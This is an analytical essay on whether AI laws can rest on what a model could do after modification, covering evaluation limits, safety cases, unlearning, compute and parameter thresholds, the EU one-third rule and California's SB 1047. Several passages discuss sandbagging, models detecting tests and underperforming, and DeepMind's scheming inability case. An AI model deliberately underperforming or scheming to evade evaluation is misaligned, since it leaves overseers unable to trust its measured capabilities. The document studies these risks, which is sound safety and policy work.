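*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can give lower bounds on a model's capability but not upper bounds. If a model completes a task, it can do at least that much. But nobody has a principled way to tell whether an evaluator has got the best out of a model. More training might raise the score, and so might better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work.

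Their main example is *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (2024), a set of security tests from Meta. One part tests whether a model can exploit a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets an attacker write more data into a program's memory than the program has set aside for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1. Meta's researchers concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence.

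Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, published new results for the same model. The original test had shown the model a whole program and demanded an immediate answer, with no room for reasoning. Glazunov and Brand let it reason, and gave it a code browser, a debugger and a way to run Python scripts. It could take up to 16 steps, and software checked its answers automatically. They also reran the original prompt for comparison. These are the average scores on the buffer overflow tests, taking the best result for each test:

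| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | With tools, 1 attempt | With tools, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

GPT-4 Turbo reached 1.00 after ten attempts with tools. The tests give partial credit, so Barnett and Thiergart are not quite right to describe its original score as exploiting 5% of the vulnerabilities. When Glazunov and Brand reran the original prompt, every solution was partial. This makes the example stronger, because the model went on to solve every test fully with no change to its parameters.

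In another row, GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from the tools, and Glazunov and Brand suspect that a model needs a certain level of ability before it can use them. But they also found that adding one sentence to the prompt, telling the model to find a vulnerability and exploit it, raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 0.26 to 0.72 over 20 attempts. An evaluator who had stopped at 0.26 could not have known that adding this sentence would raise the score.

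The gains were smaller on a harder group of tests. After Glazunov and Brand removed an unintended shortcut, GPT-4 Turbo's score over 20 attempts was 0.32 with the original prompt and 0.55 with tools. So adding a standard amount to every score cannot correct for weak elicitation.

These models are old, but experiments by Yue and colleagues and by Qu in 2025 and 2026 also found large effects from extra attempts and from a few hundred worked examples.

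Safety training can also make a capable model look incapable, because the model may refuse to answer. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, recommend testing models with and without their safeguards, and found that companies rarely did both. They add that even passing both tests establishes only a lower bound on a model's risk, because evaluators can't always bring out its full capabilities.

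### Inability arguments in safety cases

Developers still have to make decisions based on such tests. They can organise the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Many safety cases rely on an inability argument, which *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) defines as an argument that a model couldn't perform some dangerous action even if it were motivated to and nothing stood in its way.

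*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual steps for arguing that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Testers list the ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe. They then design safe proxy tasks that the model would have to be able to do for those uses to succeed, such as answering questions about bioweapons. The model must fail these tasks even after being fine-tuned on them. The developer also has to argue that the fine-tuning would have revealed the ability, that the model will stay incapable while it is in use, and that the testers are about as resourceful as real attackers.

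Each step in testing a model for dangerous capabilities can go wrong. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, note that the list of dangerous capabilities must be complete and that the tasks must be realistic. The developer must also get the model to perform close to its best, or know how far short it falls. Fine-tuning can even make a model perform worse. For example, if a model solves physics problems best by running simulations and the evaluator fine-tunes it on algebraic solutions, it may stop using simulations and score lower than it could have. A more advanced model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

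Both papers use GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, as an easy case. Its largest version has about 1.5 billion parameters, and Clymer and colleagues think it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe because its abilities are so limited. Balesni and colleagues add that we can tell from its architecture and training data, without testing it, that it can't process audio.

Even these easy cases hold only if modification is limited. Somebody could attach an audio network to GPT-2, much as Meta attached an image network to Llama 3, or retrain all of GPT-2's parameters with modern data and methods. Qwen3-1.7B is only slightly larger than GPT-2 and far more capable. If training is unlimited, the strongest remaining reason to think GPT-2 is harmless is its small size.

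For less obviously weak models, Clymer and colleagues recommend a margin of safety. The developer tests the model on easier versions of the dangerous task to measure how far it is from being able to do the real one. If it can only do beginners' exercises, better scaffolding probably won't make it an expert hacker within a year. One round of fine-tuning raised the example model's score by 29 points, to nine points below the pass mark, so a cautious regulator wouldn't be reassured. The argument would be much stronger if the model had scored only 3 after the same effort. But a margin only helps if there is some limit on how much others can improve the model.

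Safety margins also shrink as models improve. Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as potentially strong but poorly suited to very capable systems, because a model that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities. Developers are often trying to create these same abilities. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) raises this concern about Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind had argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, because it lacked either the stealth or the situational awareness to do so.

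The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model lacked these abilities on DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in ways that mattered in actual use. For example, it was unclear whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, and DeepMind had not shown that the model wasn't sandbagging. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which adapts DeepMind's case, relies mainly on oversight and other safeguards and says there is a strong case for dropping the inability argument altogether.

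All these arguments concern a limited set of circumstances. Clymer and colleagues, for instance, consider only "realistic" settings and a fixed period of use. A developer facing the widest standard would need a claim closer to a sample one in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), that a system is "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used". The paper's suggested evidence is that safety training makes the system refuse harmful requests in the scenarios tested. This doesn't support the claim, since a modification could remove the refusals.

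### Whether removed knowledge comes back

A developer might try to remove a capability instead of arguing that the model never had it. Unlearning is training that aims to make a model forget something specific, such as how to grow a dangerous virus. DeepMind's account of its safety plans, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), calls complete removal the ideal but says that it "has so far remained elusive technically".

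The usual way to check whether knowledge has been removed from a model is to fine-tune the model and see whether the knowledge returns. These tests have generally found that a short fine-tune can bring much of it back, sometimes even when the new data has little to do with the subject. This is probably because many removal methods suppress knowledge without erasing it. Leaving the material out of the original training data tends to work better, because someone then has to teach it to the model from scratch.

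These differences matter for misuse, since a capability that takes months to restore is less dangerous than one that takes an afternoon. But they make no difference under the widest standard, because somebody could teach the model the capability again even after perfect erasure. A developer that achieved perfect erasure would therefore get no legal credit for it.

### Whether proof is the wrong thing to ask for

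A good reply to this argument is that a developer should need only good evidence that its model lacks a capability. Patent offices reject perpetual motion machines even though nobody can strictly prove them impossible, and courts routinely decide cases on the balance of probabilities.

Under the widest standard, the evidence often contradicts the developer's claim. If a model of the same design has already passed the hacking test, then it is false that no training could get the example model to pass, and a more lenient standard of proof doesn't help the developer. Physicists can reject perpetual motion because it conflicts with thermodynamics, a theory they have tested in many other ways, but there is no comparable theory of what training can't do.

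Well-supported negative claims in other fields also apply only under specific conditions. Kaur compares AI testing with medicine, where regulators once took the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. After disasters such as thalidomide, they required trials large enough to detect the relevant harms. Such a trial can support the claim that a drug is safe at a certain dose for certain patients, and the manufacturer does not have to prove that no chemist could ever turn the drug into a poison.

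Barnett and Thiergart accept a limited negative conclusion of this kind for misuse. If evaluators are better than any likely attacker at getting a model to do dangerous work, their failure is a reason to think attackers would fail too. Fine-tuning access or versions without safety training can give evaluators an advantage, but they lose it if the developer publishes the parameters or somebody steals them. Shah and colleagues also point out that a bad actor may put in much more effort than the testers did. Both arguments depend on how much effort an attacker might make, which an evaluator can at least try to estimate.

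Suppose the regulator hires expert teams to use the imaginary statute's full training budget. (OpenAI has run similar tests, fine-tuning a model to make it as dangerous as the company could.) Before testing the example model, the regulator checks the teams on models whose abilities it already knows. In Kaur's illustration, the teams get a pass from 90% of the models that can pass within the budget, and wrongly report a pass for 10% of those that can't.

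If a team then fails with the example model, the odds that the model can pass within the budget fall by a factor of nine, because failure is nine times as likely for a model that can't pass as for one that can. Starting from even odds, the probability falls to 10%, and then to about 1.2% if a second team starts afresh and also fails. The teams must be independent, so a hundred prompts from one expert who learns from each reply count as a single trial. The evidence is also weaker if the model detects that it is being tested and performs below its ability. A court could still reasonably decide from such evidence that a model lacks a capability.

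The regulator could run this check only because the budget determined which models count as unable to pass. Without a budget, it would need large models that could not pass after any amount of training, and nobody knows how to identify such a model.

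## How the standard turns into a parameter count or a compute figure

A regulator that can't get proof either way still has to decide which models the law covers, so it needs something it can measure. If the law doesn't limit further training, the model's size is the main thing that can still rule out a capability, and the standard becomes a parameter count. If the law does limit it, the compute the developer has already used also matters, because it affects how much more training the model needs. The two versions can therefore rank models in opposite orders, as with Qwen3-1.7B and DatologyAI's larger but more lightly trained model.

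### How much a model can store

If a model stores each of its P parameters in 16 bits, its parameters can take 2^(16P) different settings. Suppose the model must be able to learn any one of 2^K equally likely sets of facts perfectly. It needs a different setting for each set, so 16P must be at least K. A model therefore can't reliably store more than 16 bits of arbitrary facts per parameter, however it is trained.

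Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, prove a more general version that allows for mistakes, then measure how close real training comes to the limit. They generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people, choosing details such as birth date, university and employer at random. A model can't work out one random detail from another, so it has to store them all. There are about 2 × 10^14 possible combinations, so each biography contains 47.6 bits of information, not counting the name.

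Researchers trained models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters and used each model's accuracy to calculate how many bits it had stored. When the training data presented each fact 1,000 times, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 presentations, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure using strings of random tokens. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. After training, the researchers calculated how many fewer bits it took to encode each string with the model's help, and counted that saving as memorised. As they enlarged the dataset, the total saving rose and then levelled off. For one model with 6.86 million parameters, the limit was 25.1 million bits, equivalent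 to about 36,000 complete strings, or 3.65 bits per parameter.

Models trained with 16-bit numbers stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter, and those trained with 32-bit numbers stored 3.83. Doubling the space for each parameter added only 9% to what the models stored. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data experiment on a different family of small models and got about 0.8 bits per parameter. The figure depends on the set-up, but in all three studies capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

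None of these measurements is a proven maximum. Morris and colleagues point out that training may not find the best possible parameters, so they can only measure a lower bound on capacity. A developer would have to rely on the limit of 16 bits to prove that its model can't hold something.

The capacity experiments also used small models, but other evidence comes from much larger ones. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity, such as the year an institution opened or the specialism of a little-known computer scientist. Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, which accounted for 91% of the variation. Even so, an estimate of a single model's size from its score could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

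### The smallest model that could know enough

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters could store 2 billion bits, or 250 megabytes. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, by an estimate that goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon, which makes about six bits per word. The model could therefore memorise about 330 million words, or 3,300 novels of 100,000 words each. At 3.6 bits per parameter it could memorise 6,000 novels. (This ignores the parameters it needs to know English in the first place.)

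Facts take fewer bits to store than exact wording. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks total about 20 billion words, and believe that these contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. At that rate, the 1-billion-parameter model could hold the facts from nearly 3 billion words, about two thirds of English Wikipedia.

Suppose a law names a dangerous task that requires memorising 100 textbooks of 150,000 words each. That is 15 million words, or 90 million bits. A model would need 45 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter, but only about 5.6 million at the provable limit of 16 bits. The largest version of GPT-2, which safety researchers use as an easy example of a harmless model, has more than 250 times that lower number of parameters, and the example model has 12,500 times as many. A size limit based on what is provably impossible would therefore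 exempt almost no language model that anyone uses.

Even this small exemption isn't strictly proven. The limit applies to facts chosen at random after the model is designed. Allen-Zhu and Li note that no such limit can exist for one fixed dataset, because a designer could build the data into the architecture and need no trainable parameters. A statute usually names particular knowledge, so the theorem doesn't quite cover that case.

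### Why storage limits say little about skills

The imaginary statute's hacking test depends more on skill than on stored facts. Li explains that nobody can work out by reasoning what year a university opened, so a model has to store the year, which takes about nine bits, whereas better training methods can fit a skill such as reasoning into fewer parameters. By one estimate, known as the Densing Law, capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. Li used 100 models with known release dates to test whether this holds for obscure facts, and found no significant improvement over time among models of the same size.

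A skill has to fit into a network's parameters, so there must be some smallest network that can pass the hacking test. Nobody knows its size, and there is no general method for finding it, for much the same reason that nobody can compute the shortest description of an arbitrary piece of data. A regulator could set the threshold at the size of the smallest model that has passed so far, but would have to lower it whenever a smaller one passed.

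Tools weaken the storage limit even for facts. *T1* (2025), a paper on small language models, proves that a model working alone must memorise information from its training examples to judge almost perfectly whether statements such as "23 + 34 = 57" are correct, while a model that can call a calculator need not memorise any. A search engine similarly reduces the need to memorise dates and recipes. If a statute counts what a model can do with tools, a small model can look up the 100 textbooks instead of storing them.

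So a legislature that adopts the unlimited standard gets a rule based on parameter count but no useful threshold, which it would have to choose on other grounds. It would also have to say which parameters to count, because some models use only a fraction of them for each token. Li found that the total number of parameters predicts such a model's knowledge better than the number active for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model using 8.8% of its parameters at a time lost only about a quarter of its storage capacity. A size rule meant to track what a model could know should therefore count all parameters, whereas the formula for training compute counts only the active ones.

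### Adding a training budget

The alternative is to limit the further training that counts. A model M then has a capability X if its cost to capability, the cost of the cheapest training that would produce X, is within the training budget B:

c(M, X) ≤ B

A law could measure both in money, examples or working hours, but FLOP make the connection to compute thresholds easiest to see.

If B is very large, the standard goes back to counting parameters. A modifier can discard a model's parameters and start again, so making the model capable never takes more than training a capable network of that size from scratch. Once B is enough for that training, every network of the same design and size qualifies, including one with random parameters.

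If B is very small, it covers little more than elicitation. The standard is then close to reasonably elicitable capability, and an evaluator can apply it by testing the model.

Between these extremes, the regulator increasingly has to predict what training would do, and the best-known predictions come from scaling laws. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, set out the usual form:

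loss = E + A / N^α + K / D^β

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers estimate the other values from experiments. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The second term shrinks as the model gets bigger, and the third shrinks as it trains on more data. A second, S-shaped curve then converts the loss into a score on a particular task.

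If both curves were exact, a capability would appear once the loss fell to a certain level. For each size of model, that would happen at some amount of training compute, T. (For a very small model it might never happen, because extra data doesn't reduce the second term.) A model that has already used an amount C would need the rest:

c(M, X) = T − C

So it would qualify if C + B ≥ T. The compute already spent and the budget simply add up.

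Suppose T is 8 × 10^24 FLOP for models with 70 billion parameters. The example model has used 6.3 × 10^24, so it needs 1.7 × 10^24 more, or 27% of its original training compute. A second 70-billion-parameter model, trained on 10 trillion tokens, has used 4.2 × 10^24 and needs 90% more. A budget of 30% is enough for the first model but not the second, and a regulator could calculate this from the two token counts without testing either model.

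A 30% budget would be equivalent to a lower compute threshold, because the condition 1.3 × C ≥ T is the same as C ≥ 0.77 × T. Instead of writing a capability standard with a budget, the legislature could set a compute threshold 23% below the point at which the capability appears.

### Three budgets for the example model

This table shows what three budgets would buy for the example model. The chip hours are for Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed, as in a worked example in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The cost is based on an illustrative price of $3 per chip hour.

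| Share of original compute | FLOP | Tokens | Chip hours | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002% | 1.3 × 10^20 | 300 million | 71 | $200 |
| 1% | 6.3 × 10^22 | 150 billion | 35,000 | $100,000 |
| 30% | 1.9 × 10^24 | 4.5 trillion | 1.1 million | $3 million |

The smallest budget is the one in the imaginary statute. With that budget, the example model scored 41, and the statute did not cover it. An evaluator could do hundreds of runs of this size, each with different data. The result would depend mostly on what the model had already learned, and the regulator would have little need to predict anything from compute.

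A budget of 1% is closer to what companies use. Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pre-training compute, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. For the example model, 1% is more compute than DatologyAI used to train its 8-billion-parameter model. It is still too little to train the example model again from random parameters, because it covers only 150 billion tokens, or about two per parameter. A regulator could do a few runs, but the legal standard depends on the smallest run that works. Finding that run might take hundreds of attempts, so the regulator would have to rely on predictions for the runs it couldn't do.

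A budget of 30% is enough to discard the example model's parameters and train new ones from scratch. Meta trained Llama 2 70B, its largest model of 2023, on 2 trillion tokens, less than half of what this budget allows, so the new model could be at least as good as Llama 2. Under the standard, every network of that size therefore has every capability that Llama 2 had, whatever its previous training. Previous training still matters for harder tasks. But few regulators could pay for a training run this large for every model, and none could pay for enough runs to find the best method, so most decisions would rest on size and compute.

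This reasoning is weakest where it assumes that past and future training simply add up. That is plausible if the modifier continues training on the original mixture of data, but doing so would be a poor use of the budget. If β is 0.3, which is close to published estimates, 30% more data reduces the third term of the loss formula by only 8%, and 1% more data reduces it by 0.3%. A modifier who wants a hacking model would train on data about hacking, and might succeed at a small fraction of the cost.

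Heim and Koessler argue against adding fine-tuning compute to pre-training compute for a similar reason, since researchers fitted the scaling laws to pre-training alone. Loss is also an unreliable predictor of task scores. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite cases where scores stopped improving while the loss kept falling, and a few tests on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. The sum C + B is therefore a better guide to broad abilities than to narrow ones.

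### Converting better techniques into compute

A modifier can also improve a model with techniques that need little or no training compute, and a budget measured in FLOP would miss much of their effect. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed measuring such a technique by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without it. If giving a model a web browser improves its test score as much as training it with five times the compute would, the browser's gain is 5.

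"AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining" reviews published work on tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several answers, and generating better training data. Most of the techniques improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. These techniques would hardly change the actual training compute of the example model, which is 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP. But with a gain of 5, it would perform like a model trained with 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold of 10^25. With a gain of 20, it would perform like one trained with 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, above the threshold of 10^26 in Executive Order 14110.

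A regulator could allow for the expected gain by dividing its compute threshold by that gain. With a gain of 5, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP becomes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. If every model gained by the same factor, a standard of possible capability would be equivalent to a lower compute threshold.

But the gain varies by model. When Glazunov and Brand gave several models the same hacking tools, GPT-4 Turbo improved greatly and GPT-3.5 Turbo barely improved. The gain also varies by task, which is why Davidson and colleagues needed a common scale.

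The 2023 figures are now mainly of historical interest, since they came before developers began to use reinforcement learning heavily to teach models to reason at length. Heim and Koessler still used the range of 5 to 20 in 2024. Later work suggests that some gains can't be expressed as a multiple of training compute. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe tasks on which larger models did no better than smaller ones until they reasoned step by step. If extra training compute doesn't raise a score, no amount of it can match the gain from reasoning.

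### The European one-third rule

European law already uses a figure of this kind in its one-third rule for companies that modify someone else's model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, what matters is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the share of compute is only an indicator of that. (California's SB 1047 drew similar lines at different stages, at 25% of the original compute and at 3 × 10^25 FLOP.)

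The Commission chose a relative figure because running the same data through a larger model takes more compute. Under the training formula, the modification uses 6 × N × (new tokens) and the original training used 6 × N × (original tokens), so the parameter count, N, cancels out of the ratio. For ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model, the test is therefore whether the modifier used more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. That threshold is 5 trillion tokens for the example model and 12 trillion for Qwen3-1.7B, although Qwen3-1.7B is about forty times smaller.

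If the modifier doesn't know how much compute the original developer used and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the limit at a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model that the law doesn't class as a systemic risk, that is a third of 10^23 FLOP. For the example model, the limit would be about 79 billion tokens, or 1/63 of what it would be if the modifier knew the true figure.

The rule applies only to companies other than the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that any further training by the original developer counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much compute it uses. Another company whose modification exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes, unless the original model is classed as a systemic risk, in which case that company also takes on the heavier duties.

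Few modifications come close to this size. The Commission acknowledges this in the guidelines and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking, and its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Its AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

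The one-third rule is good evidence that regulators turn to compute when they can't easily measure a change in capability, but it is less convincing as a measure of such changes. The techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed typically use less than 1% of the original training compute, so a modifier could improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would and stay far below the one-third threshold. The guidelines also exclude the compute used to train a stronger model whose answers the modifier copies. Distillation, which gave Yue and colleagues' weaker model new ways of reasoning, therefore appears to use much less compute than it would if the stronger model's training counted.

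### When the two rules become the same

A capability standard adds nothing to a rule about size and compute if cost to capability depends only on size and compute:

c(M, X) = f(N, C)

Here f is some fixed formula for each capability. Any two models with the same number of parameters and the same training compute would then need the same amount of further training to acquire the capability. A legislature could work out which combinations of size and compute put a model within the budget and write them into the law, and nobody would need to test the models themselves.

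The law would reduce to a single compute threshold if the cost depended only on training compute and fell as compute rose. It would reduce to a parameter count if only the number of parameters mattered, which is the case when further training is unlimited. If both mattered, the law would need a small table, such as one compute threshold for models below 100 billion parameters and a lower one for larger models.

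The standard reduces to size and compute as long as two models with the same size and compute always fall on the same side of the budget, even if they need different amounts of compute to learn a skill. Suppose one model needs 2% of its original compute to learn hacking and the other needs 20%. A budget of 30% covers both and a budget of 1% covers neither, so only a budget between 2% and 20% separates them.

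The condition is therefore easiest to meet when the budget is large. If the budget covers training from scratch, then whenever one model qualifies, so does every other model of the same design and size. With a smaller budget, whether a model qualifies may depend on its training data, the quality of the developer's methods, and techniques that have appeared since. To show that the capability standard distinguishes between models that size and training compute do not, a defender would need two real models that match on both measures and a realistic budget with which only one of them would qualify.

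## California's SB 1047: from possible modifications to a compute figure

In February 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophes involving the most powerful AI models. Early versions required developers to consider what other people might turn a model into, with no limit on how much further training those people might do. Over the next six months legislators added several limits, the main ones expressed as amounts of compute. The bill never became law, but its drafting history is the fullest real-world test of the argument that a standard of possible capability becomes a numerical threshold.

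### The early text

The bill applied only to "covered models." The April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if it took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, or if it was trained with enough compute that it should perform about as well as a 10^26-FLOP model would have in 2024. The example model used about a sixteenth of that compute, so the bill would have covered it only under the performance clause.

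Developers of covered models had to secure the parameters against theft, be able to shut the model down, write a safety protocol, and certify every year that they were complying. They could avoid most of these duties by claiming a "limited duty exemption", for which the model had to lack any "hazardous capability". That meant the ability to enable a catastrophe that would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. Examples were a biological attack with mass casualties, or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. (The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March version, uses the exemption's earlier name, "positive safety determination".)

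To qualify, a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, leaving a margin for safety and allowing for later modifications. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to demonstrate it. The bill defined modification as changing a model's capabilities "by any means", including new tools, the removal of safeguards, combination with other software, and additional training, with no limit on the amount.

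The bill also made original developers responsible for much of what happened to their models later. It called any modified copy of a model a "derivative model" and gave the person who made it almost no duties. Before releasing a covered model that had no exemption, the original developer had to have reasonable safeguards to stop anyone from making a derivative that caused a catastrophe. This duty applied however much training the other person added.

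Read literally, these definitions come close to the widest standard, under which hardly any model above 10^26 FLOP could have qualified for the exemption. In practice, the thresholds for covered models alone would then have determined who had duties under the bill.

Other clauses supported a milder reading. A claim to the exemption was unreasonable only if the developer had ignored a reasonably foreseeable risk or a foreseeable weakness in its testing. A risk was foreseeable only if someone else, such as the developer of a comparable model or the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had identified it by the time of release. A developer that made an honest mistake before training could also stay within the law if it reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied. A court would have had to reconcile these limits with the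 bill's unlimited definition of modification.

### Retraining, blank books and combined models

By early May the bill had attracted a lot of criticism, much of it on social media. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), who writes a newsletter about AI, collected the objections and replied to them in *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*. He supported the bill but agreed that the clause on derivative models needed fixing.

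Mowshowitz's example was an imaginary company, Acme, that takes Meta's largest Llama 3 model and trains it with another 10^27 FLOP. Meta later reported using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for that model, so Acme would have supplied about 96% of the total compute. The result would still have counted as a derivative. If Llama 3 was a covered model, Meta would have been responsible for the derivative, and Acme would have had almost no duties. The clause therefore put too much of the responsibility on the original developer rather than on the company doing most of the training.

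The AI researcher Quintin Pope pointed out that somebody could do this to any open model, no matter how harmless. A commentator who posts as xlr8harder went further and suggested that a developer arguably couldn't release even untrained weights, which is the same objection as the one about networks with random parameters. This probably misread the bill, since an untrained network has used no training compute and so wasn't a covered model. But only the compute threshold excluded untrained networks, and the definition of hazardous capability would have included them.

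Mowshowitz expected courts and regulators to reject such absurd results, but still proposed a limit. A model would stop being a derivative once somebody had trained it further with 25% as much compute as its original training used, or with 10^26 FLOP, whichever was lower. The new developer would then take over all the responsibilities.

That limit does not address Nick Moran's objection, which concerned small modifications. Moran compared the bill to a ban on selling blank books because a buyer might write something dangerous in one. Suppose a developer keeps all chemistry and weapons information out of a model's training data, and somebody then fine-tunes the model on chemical weapons manuals. In Moran's view, the person who fine-tuned the model added the dangerous capability, not the developer.

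Mowshowitz replied that the answer depends on cost. Most of the cost of a book of instructions is in choosing and writing the words, and anyone can get blank paper elsewhere. If a model needs only a cheap fine-tune before it can help with chemical weapons, its developer has already done most of the work and should bear the responsibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model would be like a blank book if the fine-tune cost about as much as the original training. This test measures the cost of reaching the capability as a share of what the model cost to make. Fine-tuning the example model on 300 million tokens of manuals would take 0.002% of its original compute, so by this measure the model is nothing like a blank book.

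The reply is persuasive about the model's general skills, such as reading and explaining technical text, which take a lot of compute to produce, but less persuasive about the chemistry. In Moran's example, the dangerous knowledge comes from the manuals, which may have taken chemists decades to work out, even though training on them takes very little compute. Mowshowitz partly allowed for this by also asking whether the fine-tuned model would help a criminal much more than the manuals alone. That is a good test, but it requires an experiment with people and manuals, which a ratio of compute figures can't replace.

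Charles Foster, another AI researcher, raised a case that no limit on training could resolve. Developer A releases a safe model, developer B releases an unsafe one, and developer C cheaply combines the two. Foster argued that A is clearly not at fault. But the bill counted combining a model with other software as a modification, and combining two models may take no training, so a 25% limit would leave A responsible.

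Mowshowitz proposed changing the comparison in the definition of hazardous capability. Under the April text, the test was whether the harm would be much harder to cause without access to any covered model. Mowshowitz wanted the comparison to be with what a criminal could do using only covered models known to be safe. If C could have caused the harm just as easily with one of those models, A's model would have made no difference and A would not be to blame.

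Foster welcomed both changes but expected more such cases to turn up, and thought it bad design for legislators to have to anticipate them all. Foster proposed a different duty, under which developers would ensure that training or releasing a model did not make hazardous capabilities "significantly easier to acquire". This replaces the question of what a modified model could do with a question about how much the developer's own model contributed. (Whether anyone could measure that contribution is a separate problem.)

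Some critics thought no developer could comply. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng objected that the bill might make developers liable for harm that other people did with their models. He wrote that the absence of such harm was "practically impossible for any AI builder to ensure." Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher whose view Mowshowitz reports, saw no way for a developer to promise in good faith that its safety protocol worked, partly because users can get around a model's safeguards.

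Mowshowitz advised assuming that users will defeat the safeguards and testing the model without them. On that basis, Mowshowitz believed it was already possible to give reasonable assurance that every publicly available model, including GPT-4, lacked hazardous capabilities. That seems right for the modifications people could realistically make in 2024, but it would be much harder to defend if modification included retraining all of GPT-4 with methods nobody had yet invented.

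### Four versions of the limit

The legislature dealt with unlimited retraining by setting a number, which it then changed twice. The table shows how the bill developed.

| Version | Limit on the retraining that the original developer answers for | What the original developer had to show |
|---|---|---|
| April | None | That it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, to get the exemption |
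| 5 June | 25% of original compute | "Reasonable assurance" that there was no hazardous capability, to get the exemption |
| 18 June, committee amendments | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk, with no exemption |
| August, final | 3 × 10^25 FLOP and $10 million | "Reasonable care" against unreasonable risk, with no exemption |

The June 5 version adopted something very close to Mowshowitz's proposal. It also required developers who made a model available for fine-tuning to give others enough information to work out whether they had reached 25%. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz called this a big and very welcome fix. The June 5 version also stated that "reasonable assurance" did not mean full or practical certainty, and it changed the comparison for hazardous capability much as Mowshowitz had suggested.

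By then the Senate had passed the bill, and the Assembly, the other house of the legislature, was considering it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, proposed replacing the 25% limit with a fixed 3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 30% of the original compute for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, but 3% for a model trained with ten times as much compute. So the fixed figure made developers of the largest models responsible for later training only up to a much smaller share of the original compute.

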